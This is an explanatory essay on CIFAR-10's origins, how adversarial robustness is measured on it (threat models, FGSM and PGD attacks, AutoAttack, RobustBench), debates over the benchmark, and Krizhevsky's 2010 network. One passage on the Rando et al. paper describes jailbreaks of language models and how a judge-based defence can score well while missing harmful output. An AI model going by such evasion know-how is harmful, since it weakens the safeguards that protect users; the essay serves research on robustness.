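# CIFAR-10 and its early convolutional baselines as reference points for robustness research

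## CIFAR-10, its rise as a standard test, and how robustness is measured on it

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and labelled as one of ten kinds of object. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton released it from the University of Toronto in 2009. It is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work. Researchers train classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures, on 50,000 of the photographs and then count how many of the remaining 10,000 each classifier labels correctly.

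Researchers also usually use these photographs to study adversarial attacks. An attacker changes a picture's pixel values so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but the classifier's answer changes from "cat" to, say, "frog". Robustness is the ability to keep answering correctly under such changes, and researchers still report CIFAR-10 scores for most methods that aim to improve it. The dataset therefore serves as a reference point, meaning a fixed dataset, model or score against which researchers compare new results. Some early classifiers serve the same purpose. The first ones to use convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, come from an unpublished 2010 manuscript by Krizhevsky and from code that he released. Researchers disagree about how far robustness work can still rely on the dataset and those early models.

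### From web searches to ten classes

CIFAR-10's photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University built over six months. Krizhevsky (2009) describes the process in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*. The researchers used several search engines, including Google, Flickr and AltaVista, to look up every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun, removed exact duplicates and pictures with too much white in them, which tended to be diagrams, and shrank the rest to 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky counts 79,000 search terms, while Souza et al. (2025) give 53,464 nouns in *How small is big enough*, a study of how CIFAR-10 shaped deep learning. The difference matters little for CIFAR-10, which uses only the terms for its ten classes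 and their subtypes.

Krizhevsky's original aim was to train generative models, not to build a benchmark. These models learn the statistical structure of images without labels, but he needed a labelled subset to check whether the features they learned were useful to a classifier. The search terms could not serve as labels, because a web search for "cat" also returns many images of other things. The Toronto group therefore paid students to clean up part of the collection.

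The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They are mutually exclusive. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

Each student received one class and looked through the search results for that word. Since one search returned only about 3,000 pictures and each class needed 6,000, the students also went through the results for narrower terms, such as "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate" for "ship". They rejected any picture that was not photorealistic or did not show one prominent object of the class. Odd viewpoints, cluttered backgrounds and partly hidden objects were welcome as long as the object remained clear. According to the instruction sheet, wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly excluding one.

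Under this procedure, a student who saw a blurry animal had already read the word "cat" and only had to agree or disagree. A question on the instruction sheet was meant to correct for this. It was whether the student would be quite likely to say the category name if asked for a single basic word for the main object. A CIFAR-10 label still records that somebody accepted a proposed name, which is weaker evidence than a free choice among ten names would have been.

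The students earned a fixed hourly wage, so they had no reason to rush, and Krizhevsky writes that he and his colleagues verified every label themselves. They then removed duplicates by computing the ℓ2 distance between pictures (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values) and discarding pictures that were too close to another. Krizhevsky doesn't give the threshold, but says it was loose enough to catch re-saved copies of the same file as well as exact duplicates. The filter missed some near-duplicates, so some test images are almost the same as a training image. Finally, the group randomly chose 5,000 pictures from each class for training, leaving 1,000 per class for testing.

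Rob Fergus, one of the makers of Tiny Images, told Souza et al. in an interview that Hinton had students at a summer school in August 2008 label pictures, using an interface that Fergus and Krizhevsky had written. Fergus also recalled that the ten categories each had subcategories, which became CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 classes. But in the 2009 report, CIFAR-100 has 20 broad groups of its own and shares no class with CIFAR-10. The report is probably more reliable where the two accounts differ, because it dates from the time of the work.

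### How it became a standard

Before 2009, neural network researchers mostly tested their work on MNIST, a set of 70,000 black-and-white handwritten digits. Yoshua Bengio, who was in the same Canadian research programme as Hinton, told Souza et al. that the group had done well on MNIST but had no comparably large set of natural images. CIFAR-10 filled that gap with ten classes, the same number as MNIST, and nearly as many pictures. The same kinds of network could run on it, but the task was much harder. ImageNet, which also appeared in 2009 and now has more than 14 million pictures, was far too large for most laboratories of the time to experiment on quickly. CIFAR-100 had as many pictures as CIFAR-10 but only 600 per class, and Bengio thought this made it too hard to catch on in the same way.

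Practical matters also helped CIFAR-10 become a standard test. Krizhevsky's official download page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, offers the whole set free as a 163-megabyte file, with a few lines of code to open it. Each picture takes up 3,072 bytes, one for each colour value, plus one byte for the label. The test images are in a separate file, so everyone who reports a test score uses the same 10,000 pictures. Krizhevsky's personal page also provides code to start from, a small convolutional network for 32-by-32 colour images. He measured it running about 140 times faster on a graphics card than an ordinary program did on a processor of the day. His later package, cuda-convnet, came with reproducible results. It misclassified 18% of test images without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training pictures) and 11% with it.

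The fixed split provides no validation set, a third group of images for choosing settings such as the learning rate. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), a thesis that uses the dataset, reports that most authors train on all 50,000 training images and choose their settings by the test score, which it calls not completely fair. After years of this practice, test scores may overstate how well the chosen methods perform.

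Souza et al. surveyed researchers who had referred to the CIFAR datasets. Around 90% of the 295 respondents rated availability and comparability as very or extremely important reasons for choosing CIFAR-10, and 72% gave label quality the same rating. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and all had already used or cited the data, so the survey provides little evidence about people who looked at CIFAR-10 and chose something else. Still, the high rating for comparability fits the way standards usually persist, since a new result is worth more when it can be compared with earlier results on the same dataset.

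Several counts show how widely CIFAR-10 came to be used, though they measure slightly different things. It was the second most common dataset, after MNIST, at NIPS 2017, a major machine-learning conference. Both *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) give this ranking as a reason for studying it. Souza et al. examined 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that used labelled datasets for tasks like those of CIFAR-10, and found that 15.4% mentioned CIFAR-10 and 19.9% mentioned ImageNet. They searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, so true use was higher. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) writes that CIFAR-10 is used in thousands of research projects a year. The largest figure, 16,145 papers, comes from *Datasets*, a page in a volunteer-built copy of the Papers with Code archive,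 which lists CIFAR-10 first. This is an undated running total and is best taken as a rough indication.

Such dominance is normal in the field. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the top 5% of computer-vision datasets were used in as many papers as all the others combined. In an AIhub interview about a study of roughly 130 research communities, researchers said that concentration on a few datasets had been increasing since 2015.

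CIFAR-10 is now of little use as a test of plain classification. Jordan puts the best accuracy of 2011 at 80.5% and cites an estimate from the same year that a person labels about 94% of the images correctly. According to Souza et al., networks began to consistently exceed human accuracy in 2014, and the dataset has been essentially solved since 2015. Papers from 2010 to 2014 that named only CIFAR-10 drew about 64% more scientific citations than comparable papers on other datasets, but papers from 2015 to 2022 had no such advantage. Robustness on CIFAR-10 remains an unsolved problem, because classifiers that label almost every unmodified test image correctly still mislabel a substantial share of them under attack.

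Training on CIFAR-10 has also become extremely fast. Jordan's network of 1.97 million parameters reaches 94% accuracy after 3.29 seconds of training on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. Souza et al. estimate elsewhere that human-level accuracy needs 10²¹ arithmetic operations, but Jordan's runs used 3.6 × 10¹⁴, nearly three million times fewer, and a measured figure should count for more than an estimate. Fast training makes it practical to repeat experiments, which is necessary because two training runs of the same method differ by chance. In Jordan's example, confirming an improvement of 0.02 percentage points takes about 133 runs on average when the standard deviation between runs is 0.14 points. Those runs would take 11.1 hours with a standard network that needs five minutes a run, but only 7.3 minutes with his. Few researchers have the computing resources to repeat an experiment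 so often on larger images.

### What counts as an attack

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes a classifier as a function $C(x)$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns one of $L$ labels. On CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, because each of the 1,024 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, and $L$ is 10. Let $y$ be the true label. An untargeted adversarial example is an altered input $x^{adv}$ for which

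$$C(x^{adv}) \neq y,$$

so any wrong answer will do. A targeted one has to produce a particular wrong answer $y^*$ that the attacker chose beforehand: $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$. The untargeted kind is easier to find, and on CIFAR-10 some wrong answers lie close at hand. Krizhevsky's classifiers of 2009 frequently took cats for dogs without anybody attacking them, and seldom took an animal for a vehicle.

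These two conditions are not enough by themselves. An attacker who may alter a picture without limit can replace the cat with a photograph of a truck, and a classifier that then answers "truck" is correct. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which sets out what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides it into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that a defence without one makes either an unfalsifiable claim or a trivially false one. Suppose somebody calls a classifier "robust" without stating a threat model. Critics can refute the claim by substituting the truck photograph if any change is allowed, but no experiment can refute it if the inventor may dismiss each successful attack afterwards as not the kind intended.

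Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who has the complete model, including all its parameters. Few real attackers would have this much access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives two reasons for the choice. Full access permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement, and a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is known. The paper also notes that the open release of models and code made the setting practical. Full access also allows adaptive attacks, which are designed using knowledge of the specific defence they target.

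On capabilities, the threat model sets a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change that an attack may make under some measure of size. Let δ (delta) be the list of 3,072 differences between the attacked picture and the original. Two measures are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the same quantity Krizhevsky used to look for duplicates.

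A computer stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. The most common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the original scale. This lets an attacker change a value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 to anything from 0 to 11, since values cannot go below 0. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image independently.

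Under an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.5, an attacker can move every value by only about 2.3 steps, or a single value by 127 steps if the others stay fixed. A change of eight steps in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A classifier can be robust under one norm but not the other, so a score is hard to interpret without the norm and budget.

People care about whether an attacked picture still shows the same thing, but nobody has a formula for that, so both norms are stand-ins. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* says such limits serve two purposes. They reflect practical constraints, such as valid pixel values and the need to escape detection, and they let researchers compare defences under the same conditions. The limits serve the second purpose better than the first, because a budget of 8/255 is precise and easy to reproduce but does not guarantee that a person would still recognise every attacked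 picture. If people no longer recognise the labelled class, the picture is not a valid adversarial image, and a classifier that mislabels it has arguably not failed.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack within the stated limit. If a model gets 9,000 of the 10,000 test images right, and an attack then succeeds on 4,000 of those, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving an image unchanged is always within the limit.

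An image counts as robustly classified only if no permitted change makes the model answer wrongly. With 17 possible whole-number values for each of 3,072 positions, a single picture has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, too many for any computer to try. Researchers instead run a search, called an attack, for versions that fool the model, and report how many images it failed to break. A weak attack misses some of these versions, so the reported figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it. To guard against weak attacks, researchers usually use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models chiefly by their AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10.

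### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The most influential defence, and the attack that goes with it, come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The idea starts from ordinary training, which looks for the parameters θ (theta) that make a classifier's average loss as small as possible. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model with parameters θ gives less probability to the right label $y$ for the picture $x$. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside this calculation:

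$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

In this expression, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the threat model permits, such as all δ whose ℓ∞ norm is at most 8/255. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any of these changes can cause on one picture. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which in practice becomes an average over the 50,000 training images. The outer minimization finds the parameters that make this average worst-case loss as low as possible. Mathematicians call this a saddle-point or min-max problem. It covers both attack and defence, since an attacker solves the inner problem and a defender solves the outer one.

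Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a neural network, for the same reason that nobody can try every version of a picture. The simplest approximation takes one step. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM, computes

$$x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change if each of the 3,072 values rose slightly on its own. The function sgn keeps only the direction of each change, +1 for up and −1 for down. Each pixel value therefore moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. A value of 100 becomes either 92 or 108, unless its gradient is exactly zero, in which case it stays at 100.

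One large step works well if the loss rises steadily across the whole permitted range, and badly if it curves. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and looks again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}} \Big( x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big) \Big)$$

$x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, and α (alpha) is the size of one step, which is smaller than ε. $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which returns the picture to the nearest permitted one when a step takes it outside the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each value separately. Suppose a value again starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient points upward every time, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would make it 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient changes direction along the way because other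 pixels have changed, the value turns back and may end at 104. The method is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which means it climbs the loss itself. For an ℓ2 budget, attackers commonly scale the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and shrink the whole change when it exceeds the budget.

During adversarial training, researchers run PGD on each batch of training images and then update θ on the attacked versions. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Small images are attractive in large part because this extra computation is manageable at 1,024 pixels, whereas on ImageNet it can use up a laboratory's budget.

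*Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports the central claim of the 2017 paper, that a network trained to resist PGD will also resist a wide range of other attacks. The 2022 paper goes further and describes models as robust to any class of attack, which the mathematics does not support. The objective covers only changes inside $\mathcal{S}$, so a network trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is not guaranteed to resist rotations, larger changes or attacks measured in other norms. Even inside $\mathcal{S}$, robustness depends on PGD having found something near the true maximum. Experiments can test this, but no theorem guarantees it for networks of this kind.

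### Three uses of a reference point

People who ask whether CIFAR-10 is still reliable often have different uses in mind, and evidence that settles the question for one use may not apply to another.

One use of robust accuracy scores is to rank training methods. The scores can be inaccurate as long as the errors affect each method equally. If two methods have true robust accuracies of 50% and 45%, and a weak attack reports 60% and 55%, both figures are ten points too high but the order is correct. Wrong labels also leave the order unchanged if every model is marked wrong on the same few images. The ranking becomes unreliable when an error affects only one method, as happens when a defence makes gradients useless to PGD without making the model harder to fool. It is also unreliable when two scores are so close that chance could have reversed their order. If the 10,000 test images are treated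 as a random sample, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, though comparing two models on the same images usually reduces the uncertainty in the difference.

Another use is to state how robust a model is, for example that it withstands every permitted change on 50% of the images. This matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model, and it is much more demanding than ranking models because errors that would cancel out in a ranking count in full. The attack has to come close to the true worst case, the labels have to be right, and the attacked images have to still show the labeled object. Training images that reappear almost unchanged in the test set could also raise the figure.

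Finally, researchers use CIFAR-10 results to predict whether a method will work on larger photographs, other kinds of data or a deployed system. Fergus told Souza et al. that performance on CIFAR-10 carries over quite well to datasets such as ImageNet, so people can try an idea on the small images first and move up if it looks promising. Bengio likewise credited work on CIFAR-10 with the tricks for training deeper networks that Krizhevsky then took to ImageNet. Both men were close to the dataset's origins, but they were speaking of ordinary accuracy. Their remarks are not evidence about robustness, which also depends on the perturbation budget, the image size and the computation needed for training. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as in a CIFAR-10 image. A defence could rank first on CIFAR-10, with a score that holds up under every later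 attack, and still fail to help on the larger images.

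## The main views on CIFAR-10 as a reference for robustness

Even RobustBench's maintainers do not claim that high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 makes a classifier safe to use. Researchers disagree about what else the scores are good for. Some want to keep the benchmark because its problem takes little compute to study, is exactly defined and is still unsolved. Others think its scores mislead people about robustness in practice. A middle position is to keep the photographs but change the attack, so that classifiers are no longer penalised for misclassifying pictures that people cannot recognise either.

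### The case for keeping the benchmark

Before RobustBench, researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, but readers often could not tell which defences made models more robust and which only made the usual attacks fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains why earlier attempts at a common test fell short. Two competitions at the NeurIPS conference, in 2017 and 2018, ended on a fixed date, so they could record only the best defences at the time. The website RobustML collected claims about defences but ran no attacks itself, and volunteers did not test the claims often enough. Researchers mostly tested new attacks on the same two public models per dataset, so some attacks may have become specialised to those models.

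The RobustBench team says it aims to identify the most successful ideas for training robust models, which means ranking methods. It runs the same attacks on every model itself, adds new models as they appear and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. It accepts only types of model that its standard attack can test reliably. It also publishes most of the models, more than 80 at the time of the paper, so that anyone can download and attack them.

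Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who can alter a picture freely can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails against small changes will also fail against that attacker. But a classifier can withstand small changes and still fail against larger ones. A low score on CIFAR-10 is therefore more informative than a high one, provided that the altered pictures still match their labels. Croce and colleagues also cite benefits of small-change robustness outside security, such as features that transfer better to new tasks and decisions that are easier to interpret.

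Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the case by describing what researchers lose when they move from problems of this kind to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Suppose two laboratories disagree about whether a defence works. On CIFAR-10 they can download the same model, agree on a budget of 8/255 and count wrong labels. If the defence is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model past its safeguards, they must first agree on which outputs count as harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge this. A defence that filters outputs in a similar way to the judge can then score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. The laboratories may also be testing different systems, since companies update their models without announcing it.

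Strong attacks are also easier to find on images than on text. An image classifier's loss is a smooth function of the pixel values, so an attacker can follow its gradient, and automated attacks have long outperformed people. Text is discrete, and people working by hand still find better attacks on language models than algorithms do. This difference affects measurement because testing with a weak attack overstates a model's robust accuracy.

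Rando and colleagues give two legitimate reasons for research on attacks: to find security holes in real systems, and to understand the phenomenon scientifically. They recommend formal, narrow problems, such as robustness within a norm limit, for scientific research. They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on those, there is little hope for the vaguer problems of language models.

Those who make this argument acknowledge that, after a decade of work, the narrow problem is still largely unsolved and many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) starts from one of the strongest published CIFAR-10 models, measures its robust accuracy at 74.1% for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and raises it to 76.4%. The improved model still misclassifies almost a quarter of the test images under attack. Defining the problem precisely has at least made it clear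 that it remains unsolved, which is much of the purpose of a test.

Some supporters make a case that doesn't rely on security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the gap between people and machines as one reason to measure robustness in its own right. Classifiers that beat people on ordinary images can fall to the level of random guessing under attack, far below even the least informed person. On this view, robust accuracy measures a kind of progress that clean accuracy misses.

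### Whether anyone would attack this way

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found more than fifty papers on defences that assumed the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within a norm limit. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey rules like these.

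They sorted attackers by what each must preserve:

- Somebody streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally must keep the match watchable, but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with obvious changes.
- Somebody entering a building under the eyes of a guard needs a face that looks natural. It does not have to resemble the attacker's own face closely.
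- A spammer must deliver an advertisement and can compose the message from scratch, so there is no original picture to stay close to.
- A thief unlocking a stolen phone by its face recognition can show the camera anything.

An attacker who needed a change that no person could detect would be more constrained than any of these. A subtle change might help an attacker avoid notice for longer, but an attacker who couldn't make one would make a visible change instead.

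The most common example in the literature was a slightly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car's designers have to handle a missing sign anyway. The same reasoning applies to cheques altered to fool a neural network. A bank would reverse the transaction once a teller compared the cheque with the amount, and forgers already have other methods.

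Norm limits also match human perception poorly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes most of the pixel values and is usually a large change under any of the common norms. To show how little a norm-based defence may cover, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the leading defence on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within its own ℓ∞ limit. When they changed only background pixels, which left every digit readable, its accuracy fell to zero. Another attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six attempts. MNIST is an easier target than CIFAR-10 for these attacks because its backgrounds are blank, but the defence had been trained in the same way as the leading CIFAR-10 defences.

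Their sharpest objection is the "test set attack", in which an attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The model that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* starts from has a clean accuracy of 93.7%, so the attack takes about 16 pictures on average, compared with about 100 for an undefended classifier with 99% clean accuracy. By this measure, the defence has made the system easier to fool. Researchers are still concerned with the loss of clean accuracy, as the subtitle of *VanillaBench* (2026), "The Hidden Accuracy Cost of Adversarial Robustness", indicates.

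Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped to introduce the small-norm test, and he dissented from this part of the paper. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, he argued, and the overall number of errors says little about that. Designers should estimate how often attacks will occur and choose a model accordingly. If a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks, a model's expected accuracy is

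$$(1-p)\times \text{clean accuracy} + p \times \text{robust accuracy}.$$

A higher rank by robust accuracy need not mean a better model to deploy. A model with 93.7% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy makes fewer mistakes overall than an undefended classifier with 99% clean and 0% robust accuracy only if attacks exceed about 7% of inputs. The method in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* raises that model's robust accuracy by 2.3 points but lowers its clean accuracy to 91.9%, which reduces total mistakes only if attacks make up more than about 44% of inputs. Few systems would ever face that many. This calculation weights all mistakes equally, and a designer could reasonably weight them differently.

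Goodfellow and the other supporters of small-norm research had hoped that solving a toy problem would help with harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues report that this had not happened by 2018. The best solutions came from training directly on the norm limit, and they did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

The two sides also draw opposite lessons from the same history. By 2018, Nicholas Carlini and others had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Gilmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure is unreliable, since computing it exactly is infeasible in general and each new attack can overturn earlier results. Supporters think it shows that the benchmark works, because the inventors had made claims exact enough for others to refute. The supporters have the stronger argument here, since weak defences would have survived longer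 under looser rules. Even so, any single score deserves caution until several people have tried to break the defence.

Gilmer and colleagues criticized security claims. They asked researchers either to model realistic attackers or to give another reason for studying small changes, and Goodfellow added that such work can be useful basic science. Rando and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between security and understanding. Researchers could accept both papers and still use CIFAR-10, as long as their conclusions are about training methods and not product safety.

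Practitioners seem to share the doubt about realism. *Ares* (2022) attributes their lack of interest partly to the usual threat model, and cites a survey in which most organisations knew of adversarial examples but described the subject as futuristic.

### Whether the standard attack is too conspicuous

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) make a different complaint about practice. They grant that CIFAR-10 is a convenient size for adversarial training, but object that AutoAttack at 8/255 is "unrealistically strong", meaning that it alters images so much that a simple detector, a separate program that looks for signs of tampering, catches nearly all of them. Other attacks fool an undefended classifier about as often and are much harder to detect. They also found that gradient-based attacks became easier to detect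 on larger images, and concluded that results on low-resolution data may not apply to practical systems.

Lorenz and colleagues worry that the leaderboard's test is so severe that it may hold back methods that would be useful in practice. Robust accuracy counts only the classifier's answer, so a system that labels pictures normally and flags suspicious ones gets no credit for flagging them.

Both groups of critics think that CIFAR-10 scores are weak evidence about real attacks, but they would change the test in opposite ways. Gilmer and colleagues think real attackers have more freedom than the rules allow and would often make changes that anyone could see, while Lorenz and colleagues think the rules already allow changes that would be detected in practice. Which criticism applies depends on the system. A detector can stop AutoAttack's images if the attacker doesn't know about it, but the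 threat model for CIFAR-10 normally assumes that the attacker knows everything about the system. Rando and colleagues note that earlier detectors of adversarial images eventually failed against newer attacks. Lorenz and colleagues tried only standard attacks, none designed to evade their detector, so their results don't show how well it would work against an informed attacker.

### Keeping the images and changing the attack

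Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, accept most of the case for the benchmark. They call CIFAR-10 a toy dataset but find it worrying that nobody has a strong defence even there, because this suggests that protecting much larger models may be impractical. They also trained a model that set a new record on the dataset. After examining the images that still fooled it, they came to think the attack was partly responsible for the failures.

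Researchers usually score robustness on the assumption that a change of at most 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. Croce and colleagues say that researchers chose the limits so that the true label should stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues dispute this for attacks on highly robust models, where some of the resulting pictures no longer show any clear object and others clearly show an object of the wrong class. For example, an attacked picture of a horse may look like a different animal to people, and a classifier that names that animal is marked wrong even though a person would give the same answer.

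From a small study with three participants, all members of their own team, they estimate that people would label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. A classifier as good as a person would therefore appear to fall about ten points short of a perfect score. For now, they propose removing the images that AutoAttack can make invalid, so that the score comes closer to a fraction of human performance. In the longer term, they want a new attack that produces only images that still fit their labels.

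This proposal would keep the dataset, the public models and much of the comparability between results, but it would weaken the exact definition that supporters value most. A computer can instantly check whether a change stays within 8/255, but only people can reliably say whether a picture still shows a horse. Gilmer and colleagues met the same difficulty when they called for better measures of similarity. Some of the best automatic methods for judging whether two pictures have the same content are neural networks, which have the weaknesses the test is supposed to measure. Removing a fixed list of images chosen by people avoids this problem only if the list also suits models that were not used to make it.

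### How the positions have moved since

Most recently, Rando and colleagues restated their position more bluntly. Their February 2025 paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, became *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* in the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The new version still recommends narrow, formal problems for scientific work, with norm-limited attacks on images as the model. It also presents the opposing case, that researchers left such problems because they were finally ready to take on real security, and that the old limits were always a simplification.

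Lorenz and his co-authors first posted *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) in December 2021 and last revised it in February 2024. In June 2024, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) listed CIFAR-10 among toy datasets in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* and wrote that it was uncertain whether AutoAttack was superior to PGD. The later paper is otherwise closer to the mainstream. They give 8/255 as an example of a limit that preserves an image's meaning, although the earlier paper said that AutoAttack appeared to push images "beyond reasonable class boundaries". Their plan for testing detectors ends with attacks designed against the detector, though they doubt that resisting such attacks should be the ultimate goal.

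Researchers still use CIFAR-10 despite the criticism. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 92 defended and 98 undefended models, and justifies the choice by citing well-established benchmarks and publicly available models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls RobustBench the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness and AutoAttack its standard tool. Continued use is weak evidence that the critics are wrong, since a shared test is convenient even for people who doubt what it measures.

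### The questions that evidence can settle

Part of this dispute is about the purpose of robustness research, which no experiment on CIFAR-10 can settle. The rest depends on five factual questions, whose importance varies with whether CIFAR-10 is used to rank methods, to state how robust a model is, or to predict what will work elsewhere.

1. Can researchers rely on the early convolutional baselines? This matters mostly for ranking. A new method looks better than it is if the older result beside it came from a poorly trained network or from a test that nobody can repeat.

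2. Are the test images and labels sound? Wrong labels and near-duplicates of training images matter mostly for stating how robust a model is.

3. Can researchers trust and compare robust accuracy scores? Both ranking and statements about a single model depend on this.

4. Do the attacked images still show their labelled class? Here the disagreement between Croce and Bartoldson matters most for stating how robust a model is. It could also affect the ranking of the strongest models if attacks on some of those models produce more invalid images than attacks on others.

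5. Do findings on small images hold on larger ones? Predictions about larger photographs and deployed systems depend on the answer. A negative one would leave CIFAR-10 rankings correct for CIFAR-10, but researchers would have less reason to care about them.

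## Whether the early convolutional baselines can be relied on

The early convolutional results are a fair record of how well the networks of 2010 to 2012 labelled ordinary photographs, but they don't measure robustness, because nobody attacked the networks at the time. The 2010 manuscript supports its main accuracy figure better than its rough appearance suggests. The later cuda-convnet code is the better baseline because other people could train the same networks with it.

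### How the 2010 network worked

In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, Krizhevsky learned features from unlabelled photographs and used labels only at the end. His model was a deep belief network, a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has a layer of visible units that hold the image and a layer of hidden units that respond to patterns in it. Training adjusts the connections between the layers until the hidden units carry enough information to rebuild the image.

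The unlabelled photographs were 1.6 million images from Tiny Images, which included the first 30 results that search engines had returned for each noun. Krizhevsky ignored the search words. He also removed the 1,000 directions, out of 3,072, along which the images varied least, and this did not visibly change the images.

The first layer had 64 filters of 9 by 9 pixels. Each filter produces a grid of responses. It uses the same weights everywhere but has a separate bias, or threshold, at each position, so a filter that is useful in only one part of the picture can stay off elsewhere. Each response $x$ then becomes

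$$y = \min(\max(x, 0),\, 6).$$

Each unit sets negative responses to 0 and responses above 6 to 6. Units that set negative values to zero are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs, and Krizhevsky added the cap at 6. In his tests, the cap led the model to learn sparse features earlier, meaning features that are off for most pictures. He also added random noise to every unit whose value lay strictly between 0 and 6, which penalised filters that were often on. In a sample of 100 images, 79% of the resulting responses were exactly zero.

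Much of the manuscript is about the edges of the image. A 9-by-9 filter covers a pixel near the middle in 81 positions but a corner pixel in only one. An RBM has to reconstruct the corners as well as the middle, so it tends to use its few filters on corners, which rarely help anyone recognise the object. Krizhevsky compared six set-ups, including one that left the edges alone. The best, his model 4, surrounded the image with a four-pixel border of zeros and added 1,024 global units. Each global unit is connected to the whole image, so these units could model the edges and leave the filters free for the interior.

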